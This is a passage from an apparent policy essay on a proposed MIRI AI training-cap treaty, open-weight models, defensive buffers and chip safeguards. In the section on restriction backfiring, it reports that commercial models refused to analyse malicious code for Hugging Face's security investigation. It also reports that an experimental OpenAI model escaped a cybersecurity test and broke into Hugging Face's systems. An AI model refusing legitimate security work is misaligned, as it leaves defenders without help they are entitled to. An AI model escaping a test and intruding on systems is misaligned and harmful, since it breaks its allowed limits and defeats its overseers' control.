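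Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or by predicting it earlier. Suppose a water company needs nine months to replace vulnerable software, and open models gain hacking abilities six months after closed ones. The company would be exposed for three months. A three-month delay in publication would close that gap, and so would a warning three months before the first closed model gained the ability.

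A training cap could remove this buffer by holding back the closed models that provide the warning. If outsiders then caught up, the first model with a new dangerous ability might be an open one, and the parties would have only the days between its launch and the release of its weights to respond. They could keep a longer buffer by letting one supervised laboratory train ahead of the outsiders, but MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent that kind of development. If the outside state was willing, an agreement to test models before release would be safer.

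The parties would also need to keep testing published models, since someone may find a way to make an old one much more dangerous, which Toner lists among the things that could defeat adaptation. Defenders can limit the damage by controlling what AI agents can reach. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who says that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions.

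### The case that restriction backfires

Open models can help defenders too. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but switched to a Chinese open-weight model because they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. If a treaty had banned that open-weight model without an exception for security work, the investigation would have been harder.

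Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more broadly that when governments restrict AI without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies, where nobody can check what they do. In one survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Gomes also points out that most countries can't train large models themselves, so open weights are one of their few ways to avoid depending on foreign companies. This gives them good reason to resist a ban.

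This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total risk. A ban that some employees ignore may still greatly reduce use, which the survey doesn't measure. The objection is stronger against a ban on using models than against a cap on training. The MIRI draft would leave existing models available as the kind of supervised alternative Gomes wants.

Gomes would build safeguards into new chips. The chips would log large training runs and report regularly to an authority, and a chip that failed to report would lose some functions. The most capable models would run only on approved hardware. These rules would do little about weights that people can already run on older chips, which will keep working for years. Because an outside state that made its own chips could leave the safeguards out, the plan needs almost as much international cooperation as the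 treaty it would replace.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* warns that even nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Advanced chips play a similar role in AI training, but nothing comparable limits the copying of a finished model.

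### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues support better defences but think these would not be enough. They suggest that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have capable models before defenders had fixed all the important systems. Superintelligence might also enable new weapons that nobody had prepared for.

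The strength of this argument depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. Suppose better defences stop 98 of 100 attempted attacks. A country can live with the result if each of the other two shuts down a company for a week, but not if one of them releases a virus that kills a million people. Adaptation is therefore a reasonable substitute for the cap against ordinary hacking and fraud, but a poor one against engineered pandemics.

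Toner's approach is weaker still against AI systems that escape human control. She says her argument doesn't cover this risk, because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Governments that adopted the cap mainly for MIRI's reasons would have no real substitute for it, though they would still need Toner's measures for any dangerous model already in circulation.

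### Accepting one level and forbidding the next

The parties could stop trying to contain an ability that is already public while still trying to contain the next one. They would lift their bans on hosting and using the published model, spend more on defence, and continue to forbid their companies to train anything more capable. This would allow more use of AI but, unlike raising the cap, no more training.

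The test ban was a similar compromise. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a complete ban because they couldn't settle how to inspect for underground tests, so they banned all other tests instead. Accepting K3 might likewise keep companies in the treaty states from turning against the cap, since they could at least use the same model as their foreign competitors.

The danger, as with a cap that rises after each foreign release, is that the parties would accept every model in turn until the treaty no longer forbade anything that mattered. They would need to agree on the next limit before any model exceeded it. For example, they might accept models that can break into small, poorly defended networks but not one that can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. Finke considers treaties that limit abilities directly in this way, but warns that nobody yet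 has definitions that a determined developer couldn't get around.

The parties would also have to keep their limits on further training and distillation to stop developers from using the accepted model to build a forbidden one.

Partial concession makes the most sense when a dangerous ability has spread but the parties still want the treaty and control most of the world's large clusters, because they can then delay the next level of capability by restraining themselves. If outsiders own most of those clusters, they will probably reach that level anyway, so the parties would do better to offer to relax the cap in return for something the outsiders might accept, such as joint testing before any weights are released.
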